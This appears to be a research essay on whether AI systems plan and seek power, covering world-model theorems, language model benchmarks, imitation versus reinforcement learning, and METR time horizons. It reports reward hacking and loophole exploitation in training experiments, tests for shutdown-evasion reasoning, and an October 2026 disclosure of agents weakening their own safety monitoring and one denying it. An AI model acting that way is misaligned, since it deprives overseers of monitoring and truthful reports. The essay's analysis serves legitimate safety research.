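The theorem assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred and performs well after a change to any relevant part of the environment. It also assumes that the agent's decision has no effect on the environment. This holds for the doctor, whose guess doesn't affect whether the patient has a fever, but not for a planner, which chooses actions for their effects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment. As it stands, the theorem could apply to a diagnostic program that never plans.

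They also proved a converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions for any objective in the same environment. A system could therefore use what it learns while pursuing one objective to pursue a very different one.

### Recovering a model from choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents whose actions do change the world. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the whole state and does not choose at random. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes.

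People can give this agent goals made of several sub-goals in order, or a choice between such goals. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence, and let δ be the agent's maximum failure rate, so that it achieves every such goal at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would. If n is greater than 1, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

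|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The mouse on the ice moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.75. The formula guarantees that the estimate of this probability is off by at most the following amounts.

| Sub-goals (n) | Failure rate 0.1 | Failure rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.20 | 0.61 |
| 101 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent must have learned a good deal about its environment if it does so on goals with a thousand sub-goals. But it may not have learned how likely rare events are. For an event with a probability of 0.001, the estimate of an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals with 101 sub-goals (n = 101) could be off by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true value. The agent might then behave as if the event could never happen.

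The proof offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose the mouse will return to the middle square ten times and try to go right each time. It can aim to end up on the right either at most r times or more than r times, and its first action shows which goal it has chosen. When r is 7, "more than 7" has a probability of about 53%, so the mouse should choose that. When r is 8, "at most 8" has a probability of about 76%, so it should switch. A switch at 8 out of 10 suggests a probability of about 0.8. With a hundred tries, the mouse would switch at 75, which gives exactly 0.75.

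The mouse has to choose a bet before it has seen how any of the tries turn out, and looking at the ice again won't show it which one to take. This counts against an older argument that agents don't need world models. As Richens and colleagues recount, Rodney Brooks proposed in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent could simply keep sensing and reacting.

The theorem doesn't extend to agents that look only one step ahead. If the mouse just has to be on the right-hand square after its next move, it only needs to know that trying to go right is its better option. It would make the same choice whether trying to go right worked 51% or 99% of the time, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one-step agent's choices place no useful limit on any of the probabilities. This exception matters little for Carlsmith's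 argument, since an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to acquire power for later use.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the whole state. The extension also shows how little skill an agent needs for the theorem to apply. Because the goals have no deadline, an agent can use its knowledge of the world only in its first choice, then act at random until the required situations come up. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if delays were penalized. It also fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, since the agent could then do as well as possible without knowing the underlying state.

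### What the theorems leave open

Real agents are not reliably competent at every goal of a given length. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they had, but the average error in the recovered model still fell as they learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on perfect consistency. The experiment is weaker evidence about the real world, which has far more states and changing probabilities.

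A bigger gap for Carlsmith's purposes is that an agent may not use the model that can be recovered from its choices. Richens and colleagues state this limitation. For example, somebody could calculate the right bet for every value of r and list the bets in a table. An observer who queried the table would recover the probability of 0.75 just as well, although the table predicts nothing.

An agent could not store its choices for every possible goal in a table, because the number of goals grows faster than exponentially with the number of sub-goals. But the proof uses only about n of these goals, and a table could easily cover those. The reason to think that a general agent works out its choices is therefore that it can handle far more goals than the proof uses.

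The 2025 theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanging world, whereas the revaluation test changes what an action leads to. Richens and colleagues show that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. An agent could meet all the conditions of their theorem and still fail the revaluation test by going through the door to the empty room.

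The recovered model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent, so it may fall far short of strategic awareness.

### Tests of language models

The theorems don't establish whether any existing system is general enough to satisfy them. Accurate predictions also aren't enough to show that a system has a coherent model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) reconstructed the street map implied by a transformer's directions for journeys in Manhattan. The map included streets with physically impossible orientations.

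Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on the simulated orbits of planets in ten million solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then gave it some further training to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G·m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A network that had discovered this law should have found the new task easy. Instead, its answers implied nonsensical formulas, such as a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), and a different formula for each sample of solar systems.

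Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Networks trained to predict moves often reconstructed the board with pieces in the wrong positions, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered "enough of" the board for the task. Such a model closely resembles MuZero's, and a planner using it would have the same problem if the objective changed.

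Those were small networks trained for a single purpose, so they are weak evidence about the best general-purpose models of 2026. One example in *HalluWorld* (2026) suggests progress. The player in a simple game finds a grey key under a boulder and later opens a grey door. GPT-4o and o3-mini, two older OpenAI models, remembered the key but gave the wrong reason why the door could be opened, while GPT-5.5 answered correctly.

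*CivWorldBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) ran a much larger test in October. Eleven language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, read reports from Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations expand, trade and fight. The models had to forecast the game, infer hidden facts such as how aggressive each civilisation was, and predict the effect of editing the game, for example by changing a treasury. To find the true effect, Li and colleagues reloaded a saved game and ran it with and without the edit.

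Models that forecast well were not consistently good at inferring hidden facts or predicting the effects of edits. Most of them predicted the direction of an effect better than chance but got its size badly wrong. The score for size was

1 − (total error / total true effect),

so a perfect prediction earned 1 and a prediction of no effect earned 0. If an edit added 10 units and a model predicted 25, it would score 1 − 15/10 = −0.5. Nine of the eleven models scored below −0.3 in the standard version of the test, which is worse than if they had predicted no effect at all. They also changed their forecasts as much after placebo edits, which had little or no relevant effect, as after real ones.

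Knowing the direction of an effect is enough for some choices, such as that of the mouse that only has to make one move, but not when a planner has to weigh a likely gain against a small risk. The agent that considered taking another department's computers needed to know whether its chance of being caught was above or below about 0.16. A planner that expects irrelevant actions to matter will also waste effort on them.

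Part of the problem was missing knowledge. On the benchmark's combined scale, where 100% represents complete knowledge of the game's state and rules, the best model reached 29%. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 51% when Li and colleagues gave it a manual of the game's rules and regularities along with software tools. A deployed agent can often look up such information, so a test without a manual may underestimate how well it could plan.

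Two other recent tests found weaknesses in how language models handle cause and effect. In *World Agent* (2026), eight language models had to keep a simulated world running as events unfolded. They did worse as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was worst at checking causal relations. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal et al., 2026) asked five language models to turn game descriptions into formal models that a planning program could use. Of 135 formal models, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 of those exactly matched the researchers' version. Some of the others may have been reasonable alternatives, since the same situation can often be formalised in several ways. But a planner that used a faulty one could follow it perfectly and still get the wrong result.

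### Does the requirement exclude any capable system?

If a system counts as having a model whenever one can be recovered from its choices, then any system that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals has one, at least in environments like those in the theorems. The requirement would then exclude thermostats and one-step agents, but no system with this general capability.

Carlsmith's requirement is stricter because the system must use its model. No theorem shows that every capable system does this, but in practice it is hard to see how a general system could avoid it, since the alternative is an impossibly large lookup table.

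The tests make it doubtful that such a system would have a single coherent model of everything. It could be excellent at hacking even if it predicted a game of Freeciv very badly. But it couldn't carry out long and varied hacking projects reliably without learning, or looking up, what its actions do to computers. Its ignorance of Freeciv wouldn't make it less dangerous as a hacker, so the world-model requirement probably wouldn't rule out many of the systems that Carlsmith worries about.

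## Imitating human plans versus choosing plans for their results

A language model can predict what an action would lead to without choosing the action for that reason. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model learns only to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. That writing is full of plans, such as recipes, itineraries, military memoirs and minutes of planning meetings, and the model has to continue them sensibly to predict the text well. It can therefore write a decent business plan, as in Carlsmith's example, simply because plans usually follow such requests. If software runs its commands, the model can also follow a plan, by opening a file, editing it and running a test in the order a programmer would.

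Pre-training does not reward the model for the effects of its words. The model predicts the next word of a document that already exists, so its prediction can't change what that word is. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* concludes that instrumental convergence does not apply to pre-training.

### Simulators and personas

This view of language models goes back to *Simulators*, an essay that the writer Janus published in September 2022. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts, earlier writers on AI safety had divided future systems into agents, which pursue a goal without further instructions; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. Janus argued that language models like GPT are none of these, and that they instead simulate whatever produces text, including people with goals.

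Suppose a model writes a scene in which a thief and a detective try to outwit each other. Both characters have plans, and the model continues both equally well. If the plot requires the thief to make a mistake, the model will write the mistake. The thief's goal helps predict the thief's next line, but attributing that goal to the model would be wrong.

Later work applies the same idea to the helpful assistant that users talk to. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that models acquire a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from pre-training. Further training is thought mainly to select among these personas, and much less to give the model a new goal. He also mentions a hypothesis that the mechanisms driving Anthropic's Claude models first arose as ways to simulate characters, such as those in a novel. If so, the document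 of principles that Anthropic uses in training works like a description of a character for the model to play.

One of Anthropic's experiments supports this. The company told a Claude model not to cheat, but trained it in environments where cheating earned rewards. The model cheated, then began to behave destructively in other ways, as though playing a bad person. Anthropic solved the problem by telling the model to cheat whenever it could and explaining that this would help the company understand its environments. The model had the same opportunities to cheat, but cheating no longer suggested a bad character. The change in its behavior is hard to explain if the model had only learned which actions earn rewards.

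### How an imitator would differ

An AI that imitates people should seek power only where they would. The AI agent in the earlier example could finish a data analysis by this evening with probability 0.6 on its own computer, or 0.9 by taking over another department's computers. A planner that chooses plans only by their chance of finishing on time will always take over the computers. If only 5% of people in that situation would do so, a perfect imitator will do it 5% of the time, however useful the computers are. *How would a language model become goal directed* therefore sees little safety risk in a model that imitates someone with good aims. But human writing also describes frauds and coups, and Amodei worries that science fiction about AI rebellions could shape how models expect themselves to behave.

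A system that imitates people can also pass the revaluation test, which checks whether a system changes its choice when the results change. For example, a model might advise a traveller to apply for a visa at a consulate that has closed, but if the prompt mentions the closure, a good imitator will suggest another consulate, because a person would.

Situations in which people reliably plan badly make a better test. For example, people often underestimate how long their projects will take. A model that imitates human project plans should write an equally optimistic schedule, even if it can explain, when asked, that such schedules usually overrun. A system that chose the schedule for its results would allow for the delay. However, a model that writes a realistic schedule may only be imitating an unusually good planner.

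*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* argues that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that founded and ran innovative companies for years must have some way of finding actions that work. The essay considers only two ways workable. The AI could search for actions that fulfil its desires, which would make it ruthless by default, or it could copy skilled humans, which would not. It attributes the abilities of language models almost entirely to copying, but argues that copying cannot take them far beyond what humans have already done.

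The essay's author imagines sealing millions of language models in a box with a virtual world for thousands of years. Humans in a similar position invented language, science and industry. The author thinks the models could do the same only if something kept selecting the new ideas that worked, and that the influence of human text would fade as this selection continued. A reader replied that the author was describing bad imitators, since a perfect imitator of people would learn and invent as people do, and might also copy the social instincts that stop most people from being ruthless.

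The reader is right about perfect imitators, but the essay's claim about the limits of imitation is more plausible for real models. They learn mostly from what people have written, which leaves out much of how those people learned it. Developers now also train models on results, so if such a model goes far beyond human work, we can't infer how far imitation alone could have taken it.

### When imitation makes no difference

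Arbital lists imitation among the proposals for making AI useful without having it choose actions by their consequences. Its objection is that an AI that imitates a human reasoning about consequences must represent that reasoning internally. For example, to reliably predict a grandmaster's move in a position nobody has played before, a model has to work out something close to what the grandmaster would work out, not just know how grandmasters talk. The objection is weaker for familiar positions, where the model can rely on what people usually play.

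Representing a plan is different from acting on it. A novelist can work out how a character could poison a rival without harming anyone. But if an AI agent's model plays an embezzling accountant and writes a command to transfer money, the software around the model may carry out the command. The company then loses the same amount whether the model was pursuing the money or predicting what an embezzler would do.

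Carlsmith's definition can cover such an agent because a planner may consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith writes in his 2025 essay that his discussion still applies to the whole agent when developers build it from separate modules. A model that faithfully imitates a planner, combined with software that carries out the plans, may therefore be close enough to an agentic planner even if the model alone is not.

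The distinction still affects how long a goal lasts and which copies of a model share it. If a model is imitating human plans, one copy might play an embezzler while another plays the auditor who catches the embezzler, and either may drop its role when the user changes the subject. Disempowering humanity would probably take a plan that survived many changes of subject, so a model that briefly plays a schemer is less worrying than one with a persistent goal. But developers want agents to stay on task for days, and an agent that can do this could also keep playing a schemer for days.

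### What training on results adds

After pre-training, developers usually give a model further examples to imitate and then train it by reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage, describes a repeating cycle. The model makes several complete attempts at a task, a reward function scores each one, and an update makes the moves that led to good scores more likely. Imitation and reinforcement learning therefore maximise different quantities:

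- imitation: the average of log π(y | x) over human examples y
- reinforcement learning: the average of r(x, y) over the model's own attempts y.

Here x is the task, π(y | x) is the probability that the model responds with y, and r is the score. Imitation rewards a response for matching what a human would write, while reinforcement learning rewards it for its result.

If the agent with the data analysis takes the computers with probability p, its chance of finishing is

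0.9p + 0.6(1 − p) = 0.6 + 0.3p.

This is highest when p = 1, so training that rewards only finishing will push the agent from taking the computers 5% of the time towards always taking them. Developers often limit such changes with a penalty for moving away from the original model. For a single choice, the best policy under a common form of this penalty is

π(a) ∝ π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β),

where π₀(a) is the original probability of action a, r(a) is its average reward and β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.3, the agent would take the computers about 13% of the time. With β = 0.1 it would take them 51% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 96%. A model can therefore be anywhere between imitating people and doing whatever gets the best results.

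*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes a disagreement about how much this training adds. Some researchers argue that it can improve on the original model, while others find that it mostly makes the model's existing good answers more frequent. One difficulty is that a model can't learn from a success it never has. Suppose a plan needs 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and the model has to guess. If it is rewarded only for complete success, it will need about 2²⁰, or a million, attempts to succeed once. If it can check each choice as it goes, it will need about 40 checks. The paper proves that rewarding only the final outcome may require exponentially many attempts in the worst case, and that rewarding individual steps can avoid this problem. Training on final results should therefore strengthen a shortcut that people sometimes take, such as borrowing computers,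 more easily than it creates an elaborate plan that nobody has ever described.

Selecting behaviour by its results could produce a pseudoconsequentialist, a system that repeats what worked before without predicting results. In an example that OpenAI cites, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the game level. The agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a different mistake, in which a model pursues whatever its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests related motives that training might favour, such as wanting to be deployed.

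*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* describes how such training could turn the rule "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", because a grader can penalise only the lies it detects. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers trained language models in four kinds of environment with loopholes, including one where a model could tamper with its reward and one where it evaluated itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This shows that the results of their actions shaped their behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the models foresaw those results.

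Training on results may also change which character a model plays. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which a player can gain by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner. It also became more selfish in other tests, including dividing money and answering a questionnaire about narcissism. The questionnaire offers no payoff, so a shift towards a selfish persona explains the change in answers better than the model having learned only to maximise payoffs.

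### Measuring instrumental goals during training

In 2025 Yufei He and co-authors developed InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks, to investigate whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. The tasks test whether a model's responses contain reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself, hacking, deceiving people, hiding unwanted behaviour or strategically appearing aligned.

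*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used these tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. The model was first trained to imitate examples, then on preferences between pairs of answers, a method related to learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning followed, on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the responses.

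| Stage of training | Responses with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% |
| After training on preferences | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate for a larger model in the same family fell from 35.5% after imitation training to 22.4% at the end of training, though Alparslan and colleagues did not test the stages in between. Their findings count against the prediction that more training on results always produces more instrumental reasoning. They suggest that checking answers to mathematics and programming problems gives a model little reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. The penalty for moving away from the original model may also have limited the change.

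After imitation training, and before any training on results, the model produced instrumental reasoning in 19 of the 76 tasks (25%). Such reasoning in a model's text is therefore not good evidence that the model has learned to choose actions for their results.

The decline is not good evidence of the opposite either. A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o about only 55% of the responses at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The researchers cut off responses at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), so if the model learned to reason at greater length, more of its later responses may have ended before it described what it would do. A model can also stop writing about a strategy without becoming less likely to use it.

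### Are real models too complicated to be ruthless?

Amodei uses the persona view to criticise the older argument about power-seeking. As Amodei describes that argument, power helps with almost every task, so a model trained on enough different tasks will learn to seek power and will then do so in the real world. Amodei thinks this wrongly assumes that models are "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursue it by whatever means work best. Anthropic's researchers have found models to be much more psychologically complex. Training can also teach a model how to carry out its tasks, so it doesn't have to work out every method from the goal alone.

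In a passage that a reader quotes under the blog post *On the adolescence of technology*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replies that the number of goals makes no difference. Suppose a superintelligence wants both staples and paperclips. The first unit of resources it spends on staples is worth 5 to it, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before, while every unit spent on paperclips is worth 0.01. The ninth unit for staples is worth about 0.02 and the tenth slightly less than 0.01, so with a million units to spend, the system will use nine for staples and the other 999,991 for paperclips. A hundred goals would give a similar result if one of them could always use more resources.

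This is a good reply to the claim that having many goals makes a system safe. But it assumes that the system adds up the value of its goals and maximises the total. Amodei also questions that assumption, because a persona may include ways of working and a reluctance to use certain methods. A programming agent with such a persona could understand that taking over a data centre would help it finish its program and still just write the program.

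The blog post replies that consequentialism isn't necessary either, since a system that cared about virtue might also conclude that it should become more powerful. That may be true, but a virtuous system would reject many ways of getting power, so this doesn't come close to showing that it would disempower humanity. More importantly, the post claims that psychological complexity is a way of coping with limitations and will disappear as AI becomes more capable, and it compares this to people becoming highly advanced in a field. Chess champions do increasingly play whatever wins, but they remain as complicated as anyone else away from the board.

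Amodei has better evidence about existing models, while the critics are mainly making a prediction about much more capable ones. *Power seeking agents will likely be developed* gives a more specific reason for that prediction. It predicts that reinforcement learning on long tasks will turn imitators into consequentialists, and that it will be difficult to stop everyone from building them. The example of the borrowed computers suggests that the speed of this shift should depend on what the training rewards and how closely developers keep the model to its original behaviour.

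Amodei still thinks models may be dangerous, because they become more coherent as they learn to do longer tasks, and some of their strange behaviour may be both persistent and destructive. A model might even seek power because it has a power-hungry personality, much as some people enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind. In that case, its ability to plan would make it more effective but would not explain why it sought power. Carlsmith sets this case aside in his main argument.

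### OpenAI's disclosure of October 2026

In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One of the agents later denied doing so.

The agents may have been choosing actions for their results. They may have predicted that the monitoring would interfere with their tasks, and the one that denied weakening it may have predicted that telling the truth would lead someone to intervene. This would be a small example of the reasoning behind instrumental convergence.

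The agents' behaviour also fits the persona view. Human engineers sometimes switch off a warning that keeps interrupting them and later deny it. A model playing an overzealous engineer might do the same without comparing the results of honesty and lying. Alternatively, training on results may have given the agents a habit of removing whatever blocks a task. The agents' behaviour is consistent with all three explanations.

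OpenAI could learn more by repeating the tasks in a safe copy of its systems and changing the results of the agent's actions. For example, it could tell the agent, before the agent touched the monitoring, that weakening the monitoring would make the task fail. An agent that had weakened it in order to finish the task should now leave it alone, while one that had acted out of habit might weaken it anyway. An agent playing an engineer would probably leave it alone too, since a real engineer would. To test for a persona, OpenAI could keep the results the same and change the role the prompt gives the agent, such as from a troubleshooter under pressure to a careful auditor. A large change in the agent's behavior would make the persona explanation more likely.

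The denial needs a separate test, because an agent might weaken the monitoring for one reason and lie about it for another. OpenAI could tell the agent that the task was already complete and that admitting the change would have no consequences. If the agent believed this and still denied making the change, it would be less likely that it was lying to protect the task.

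## The ways in which planning comes in degrees

One system can plan more than another in some respects and less in others. A chess engine may search twenty moves ahead but represents only the board, while someone choosing where to have lunch may look only an hour ahead but knows a great deal about the world. Some of these differences matter much more than others to Carlsmith's argument about power.

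### Seven dimensions

A planner's horizon is how far into the future it considers the results of its actions. This is different from the number of steps in its plan. Paying into a pension is one simple step with results forty years away, while a chess engine may consider dozens of moves in a game that lasts five minutes. The argument about power depends heavily on the horizon, because getting power usually costs something now and pays off later. Suppose an agent does one unit of work a day, and could spend five days getting a second computer that would double its speed. Over the next H days it would do H units of work without the second computer and 2(H − 5) with it, so getting the computer is worthwhile only if

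2(H − 5) > H, or equivalently H > 10.

An agent that looks a week ahead has no reason to get the computer, but one that looks a month ahead does.

The breadth of a world model is how much of the world it covers. The argument about power requires a model that covers things like money, computers, people's reactions and the system itself. Richard Ngo points out in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) that an AI might learn a highly sophisticated model of the world that leaves out the AI and its outputs. Such a system might predict exactly what a company would lose if a certain computer failed, while its model left out the fact that it was running on that computer. It would then have no reason of its own to protect the computer.

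Planners also differ in the range of options they consider. The number of options matters less than what they include. A chess engine may compare millions of lines of play, but they all consist of legal moves, whereas a coding agent might consider only three plans, one of which involves taking over more computers. Ngo's example of a narrow range is a question-answering system that considers only which sub-problem to solve first. The argument about power doesn't apply to such a system, however well it chooses among its options.

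Flexibility is the ability to change a plan when it fails. The standard example of inflexibility is the digger wasp *Sphex*, which leaves its prey at the entrance to its burrow, inspects the burrow, and then drags the prey inside. If someone moves the prey a little during the inspection, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and may do so many times. Writers on agency call such behaviour "sphexish". A sphexish system could take over an unguarded computer but would be stuck as soon as someone changed the password. Seizing power from people who resist requires much more flexibility, because they keep changing the situation.

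It is not very reassuring if planning drives only a small share of a system's behaviour. The system could act out of habit most of the time and plan only when something threatened to stop its work, which is when a planner would have a reason to resist.

A system is coherent over time if it keeps working towards the same thing and its parts don't work against each other. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that intentions have "inertia", meaning that a decision stands until there is a reason to reconsider it. A planner with too little inertia keeps starting new plans, and one with too much behaves like the wasp. Taking over a few computers might require only a few minutes of coherence, but disempowering humanity would probably require it for far longer, or across many systems.

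The last dimension is the scale of the objective, meaning how much of the world it concerns. Someone who wants to keep one bonsai tree alive for a century has a long horizon but a small objective. They have reason to save some money and find a successor, but not to run a country. Ngo considers scale a crucial trait for AI systems that act in the real world. Developers train AI systems in settings much smaller than the world, so a system would have to generalise from small goals to acquire large ones. He thinks this could well happen, because some people care about events centuries away even though human evolution didn't select for that. He also expects developers to aim for large-scale goals, because an AI that runs a company would have to weigh worldwide consequences over years or decades.

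### How published schemes divide the same ground

Ngo's own list has six traits, each of which is a spectrum:

- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world
- planning: it considers many possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones
- consequentialism: it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes
- scale: its choices are sensitive to effects that are far away or a long time in the future
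- coherence: its parts are united behind the plan that it judges best
- flexibility: it adapts its plans as circumstances change.

He thinks a calculator probably has none of these traits. He counts a GPS navigator as consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers when traffic is heavy. Most animals are self-aware, consequentialist and coherent to varying degrees.

*The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) presents a public database of AI agents in use at the end of 2024. Its scheme uses four properties that Alan Chan and co-authors proposed in 2023. One is underspecification, which means the system can achieve a goal without precise instructions. Another is directness of impact, which is high when the system's actions affect the world with little or no human involvement. The other two are goal-directedness, which means the system acts as if it were pursuing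 an objective, and long-term planning.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel proposed in 2025 describing each agent by a profile instead of a single score. Each profile has ratings for the agent's autonomy, its efficacy (how much it can affect its environment), the complexity of its goals, and its generality. The schemes overlap with the seven dimensions roughly as follows.

| Dimension | Ngo | Chan and co-authors | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
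|---|---|---|---|
| Length of horizon | Planning, scale | Long-term planning | Goal complexity, in part |
| Breadth of world model | Self-awareness, in part | – | Generality, in part |
| Range of options | Planning | Underspecification, in part | – |
| Flexibility | Flexibility | Underspecification, in part | – |
| Share of behaviour driven by planning | – | – | – |
| Coherence over time | Coherence | Goal-directedness, in part | – |
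| Scale of objective | Scale | – | Goal complexity, in part |

Directness of impact, autonomy and efficacy are missing from the table because they depend partly on how people deploy a system. If a programmer has to approve every command that a coding agent suggests, the agent's impact is less direct than if it runs the commands itself, but it may plan in the same way. These properties are more useful for estimating how much harm an agent could do than for deciding whether it has any reason to seek power.

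None of the schemes separately measures how much of a system's behaviour comes from planning, perhaps because this is hard to observe.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later, Carlsmith contrasts two ways a system could pursue goals. A system with "clean" goal-directedness has something like a slot that holds its goal and a separate engine that works out how to achieve whatever is in the slot. A system with "messy" goal-directedness pursues goals through a tangle of habits, impulses and rules of thumb, in which it is hard to separate what the system wants from what it believes or can do.

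Carlsmith treats this as a spectrum and suspects that humans are somewhere in the middle. People can make a reasonable attempt at almost any task described to them, which suggests they have a planning mechanism they can apply to new goals. But someone walking past a jar of cookies may also take one without deciding to.

More capable systems will not necessarily be clearer examples of planners. A bond trader with good instincts will often do better than one who reasons explicitly about every trade, although the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency markets. Training in many different environments should favour explicit reasoning, while training for speed in a narrow range of environments should favour habits.

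Clean and messy systems would respond differently if their goals changed. A clean system would immediately apply all its abilities to the new goal. A messy one might not, because its abilities and values may depend on each other. Carlsmith gives the example of two equally able people who apply for a job on a factory farm. Bob cares about animals and wants to earn money to donate to animal charities, while Fred enjoys the work. Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will distract him and make him gentler with the animals than the job requires. Similarly, a messy AI system that only pretended to share its developers' goals might do its tasks worse than one that really shared them.

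A system with messy goal-directedness can still be dangerous. Carlsmith notes that humans are messy and some of them seek power. But messiness makes some dangers less likely than others. A system that fakes good behaviour for years has to base that behaviour on a long-term calculation and be ready to abandon it at the right moment. This probably requires cleaner goal-directedness than an impulsive attempt to take over some computers does.

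### How long a task can AI agents complete?

The best-known measurements related to these dimensions come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced its measure, the 50% time horizon. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI agents attempt the same ones. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the system completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of the form

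P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the system's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the probability is 1/2.

METR's earlier tests showed time horizons doubling every four months, or growing eightfold per year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In May 2026, METR noted on its web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

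METR explains that a 16-hour time horizon measures how difficult a task is, and that agents usually finish several times faster than people do. A model with this time horizon does not necessarily work for 16 hours, let alone plan that far ahead.

A system's time horizon can also grow without the system looking any further ahead. Suppose an agent considers only the next step of a task and gets each step right with probability q. It completes n steps with probability qⁿ, so its chance of success falls to one-half after about 69 steps if q = 0.99 and about 138 steps if q = 0.995. Halving the agent's error rate therefore doubles its time horizon, although it still looks only one step ahead. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth they observed mainly to greater reliability and adaptability to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This is better evidence of flexibility and coherence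 than of a longer planning horizon.

Real agents' failures are spread less evenly across tasks than in this calculation. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. It seems to have lacked something that particular tasks required, which may or may not have been the ability to plan.

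METR excludes tasks that are long only because they are repetitive. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals another problem and the agent has to remember what it has already tried. A system that can do this must keep track of its work, but it could still deal with each problem only as it arises. Conversely, a short task can require deep planning, as when a grandmaster solves a chess puzzle in a minute by looking ten moves ahead.

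The results also depend on the kind of task. A January note from METR (2026) reports time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, partly because of poor perception. It puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The November tests included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

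Statisticians have questioned how much the exact figures mean. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The growth is better established than any single figure. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those times could make the time horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter.

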